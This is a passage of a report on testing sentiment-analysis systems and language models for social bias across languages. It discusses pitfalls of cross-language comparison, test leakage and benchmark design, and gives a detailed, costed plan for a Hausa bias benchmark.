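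Hindi's lower average was not evidence of less bias, because Hindi scores followed a different pattern across the items, and biases in opposite directions partly cancelled out, as they do in a mean score gap.

Comparisons between systems in the same language avoid this problem. Researchers can also compare the direction of a change across languages. If switching to a multilingual model raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.20 in German and from 0.12 to 0.18 in Korean, that would be evidence that the switch increases bias in both languages, though nobody could tell from these figures which language has the worse software.

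### A good result can mislead

Talat and colleagues warn that bias measures can create a "veneer of fairness" while discrimination continues. A test can only detect the biases it was designed to measure. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* notes that the Equity Evaluation Corpus mentions no racial groups other than African Americans and European Americans. A system that shows no bias on this corpus could still be biased against people with Hispanic or Arab names.

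Programming mistakes can also invalidate a test without anyone noticing. Kumar deliberately put common mistakes back into the analysis, such as swapping the "stereotype" and "anti-stereotype" labels. With the labelling mistakes, the models appeared to lean slightly against stereotypes in English, and every difference between languages looked like chance.

Small tests can also miss bias. With about 360 items per language, Kumar's analysis detected an artificial shift of 0.06 in 94% of trials, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Anyone who publishes a null result should therefore report which groups the test left out and how large a gap it could have detected, which is easy to check by planting a known bias, as Kumar did. A company could still advertise a good score as proof of fairness, but customers and journalists could use this information to challenge the claim.

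### Public tests leak into training data

Mitchell and colleagues release *SHADES* only to people who accept a licence that forbids training language models on it. The rules are stricter for languages with fewer resources, because people could use the data to generate more stereotyped text, which would make up a larger share of the text in those languages. But the licence depends on users' honesty and does not prevent someone from copying sentences from the dataset onto a public web page.

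Sentiment tests have the advantage that sentences like "Latoya feels angry" state no stereotype and are harmless to publish. The remaining risk is that models memorise them. A benchmark's makers could publish the word lists and most of the templates but keep some wordings private. If a system has a much smaller gap on the public wordings than on the private ones, it may have seen the public ones. The private part should be small, since outsiders cannot check it for mistakes like those in the printed Spanish and Arabic word lists.

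### Large languages may take most of the effort again

Almost two thirds of the bias tests that Gamboa and colleagues counted were in Indo-European languages. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) notes that earlier versions of BBQ were mostly made for well-resourced languages of rich countries. The paper introduces a version for the Philippines that follows the procedure used for the Korean one.

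Newer benchmarks are covering more languages. Besides the Filipino and Bangladeshi versions of BBQ, there are now *IndoBias* (2026) for Indonesian languages and a Nepali dataset in *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), with over 2,400 sentence pairs, mostly about gender roles. But these benchmarks test for stereotypes in language models, not for bias in sentiment analysis. Mitchell and colleagues also name sub-Saharan Africa as a region that *SHADES* should add.

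A procedure that any team can copy would make small languages easier to cover, because a team would not have to wait for the benchmark's owners, though it would still need funding.

### Three ways to design it

| Design | Local prejudices | Comparing systems in one language | Comparing languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test translated into all languages | Only those it shares with the original | Yes, for imported categories | Looks easy, but scores may not be equivalent |
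| Separate local tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared procedure, local groups and sentences | Yes | Yes | Only the direction of changes |

Translating an existing test is the easiest way to build a multilingual benchmark. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) used DeepL to translate the first 100 BBQ questions for each of five kinds of identity into five languages, then tested GPT-4 on them. A few people can do this quickly, but because BBQ covers American prejudices, they learn little about prejudices elsewhere. Rowe and colleagues, who tested gender stereotypes in 30 European languages, concede that one approach for all of them cannot capture how bias differs from place to place.

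Separate local tests, such as the Nepali one, can fit their societies best, but each team chooses its own format, measure and checks. If one team reports the share of labels that change and another reports average scores, readers cannot tell whether the same engineering choice had the same effect in both languages.

A shared procedure fixes the steps and the reporting but leaves the groups and sentences to local speakers. Reuse of the Korean method in the Philippines shows that this can work for question answering. Sun applied a similar idea to Reddit posts by translating only the search terms and keeping posts in their original language. Three native speakers had to agree on each post, and about one in five retrieved posts ended up in the dataset. But Sun used the same pairs of groups, such as White and Black people, in all four languages rather than choosing pairs for each one.

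A shared procedure is the best of the three designs for this purpose, because a company usually has to choose between systems for one language and does not need to know whether German software is more biased than Japanese software. In sentiment analysis, the German and Japanese tests by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues come closest to this design, since they used local sources to choose which minorities to test.

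### What the shared procedure would take in Hausa

Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, would be a good place to start because it has labelled sentiment data and Gamboa and colleagues counted no bias tests for it. The numbers below are one reasonable plan.

Two native speakers, one from Nigeria and one from Niger, would write the sentences with a researcher. To pick the minorities, they would need at least two independent sources, such as a human rights report and a sociological study. They might choose Igbo or Fulani people in Nigeria and a different group in Niger.

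The benchmark's builders would ask about 100 Hausa speakers which group they associate with each of 60 first names, and keep the names on which at least 80 agree. An Igbo name often also suggests that its owner is Christian, so the builders should not describe a gap in sentiment scores as purely ethnic in the published results.

Six templates, each in four wordings and with 20 emotion words, would give 480 sentences with a blank for the person. The benchmark would also include 60 sentences that express no emotion, because gaps tend to be larger in neutral text. With 12 pairs of names or nouns for gender and 12 for the minority, the 540 sentences would give 540 × 12 = 6,480 counterfactual pairs for each.

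The two names in each minority pair should have the same gender, because Hausa grammar marks gender. "He got angry" is *ya yi fushi* and "she got angry" is *ta yi fushi*. The names should also be about equally common in the training texts, or the test may only measure how a model handles rare words. The writers would add 250 real, labelled tweets that mention a person and swap the names in those too.

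**Number of pairs.** A standard formula gives the number of independent pairs needed to detect a gap 80% of the time:

n = 7.84 × variance of the differences / gap²

Suppose the system labels texts 1 (negative), 2 (neutral) or 3 (positive), and the smallest gap worth finding is 0.06, or 3% of the range. If the minority sentence scores one step lower in 18% of pairs and one step higher in 12%, the gap is 0.06 and the variance is about 0.30. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.0036, or about 650 pairs.

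The plan has ten times as many, but they are not independent because each name recurs 540 times. The researcher should therefore first average the gap for each of the 12 name pairs. Without bias, ten or more of the 12 averages would point in the same direction only about 4% of the time.

**Checks.** A third native speaker, who did not write any sentences, would read all 540 with one person in the blank, and the 250 tweets. The researcher would also run three tests:

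- A control test pairs Hausa names with other Hausa names. If this alone produces a gap of 0.04, a gap of 0.05 for Igbo names means little.
- A planted bias lowers the label of six in every 100 minority sentences by one step, to confirm that the analysis finds it.
- Five training runs of each fine-tuned system show how much the gap varies by chance. For a prompted model, several prompts and repeated runs do the same job.

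**What to publish.** For each system, the published results should include:

- its accuracy on ordinary Hausa tweets;
- a contingency table for each comparison;
- the mean score gap for each training run, wording and name pair, with neutral sentences and real tweets listed separately;
- the control gap and the smallest gap that the test could detect;
- who chose the groups and names, which groups they left out, and which varieties of Hausa the writers speak.

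The writers would need about 80 hours, the researcher 80, the reviewer 13 and the survey respondents 25. At $50 an hour, that comes to about $10,000.
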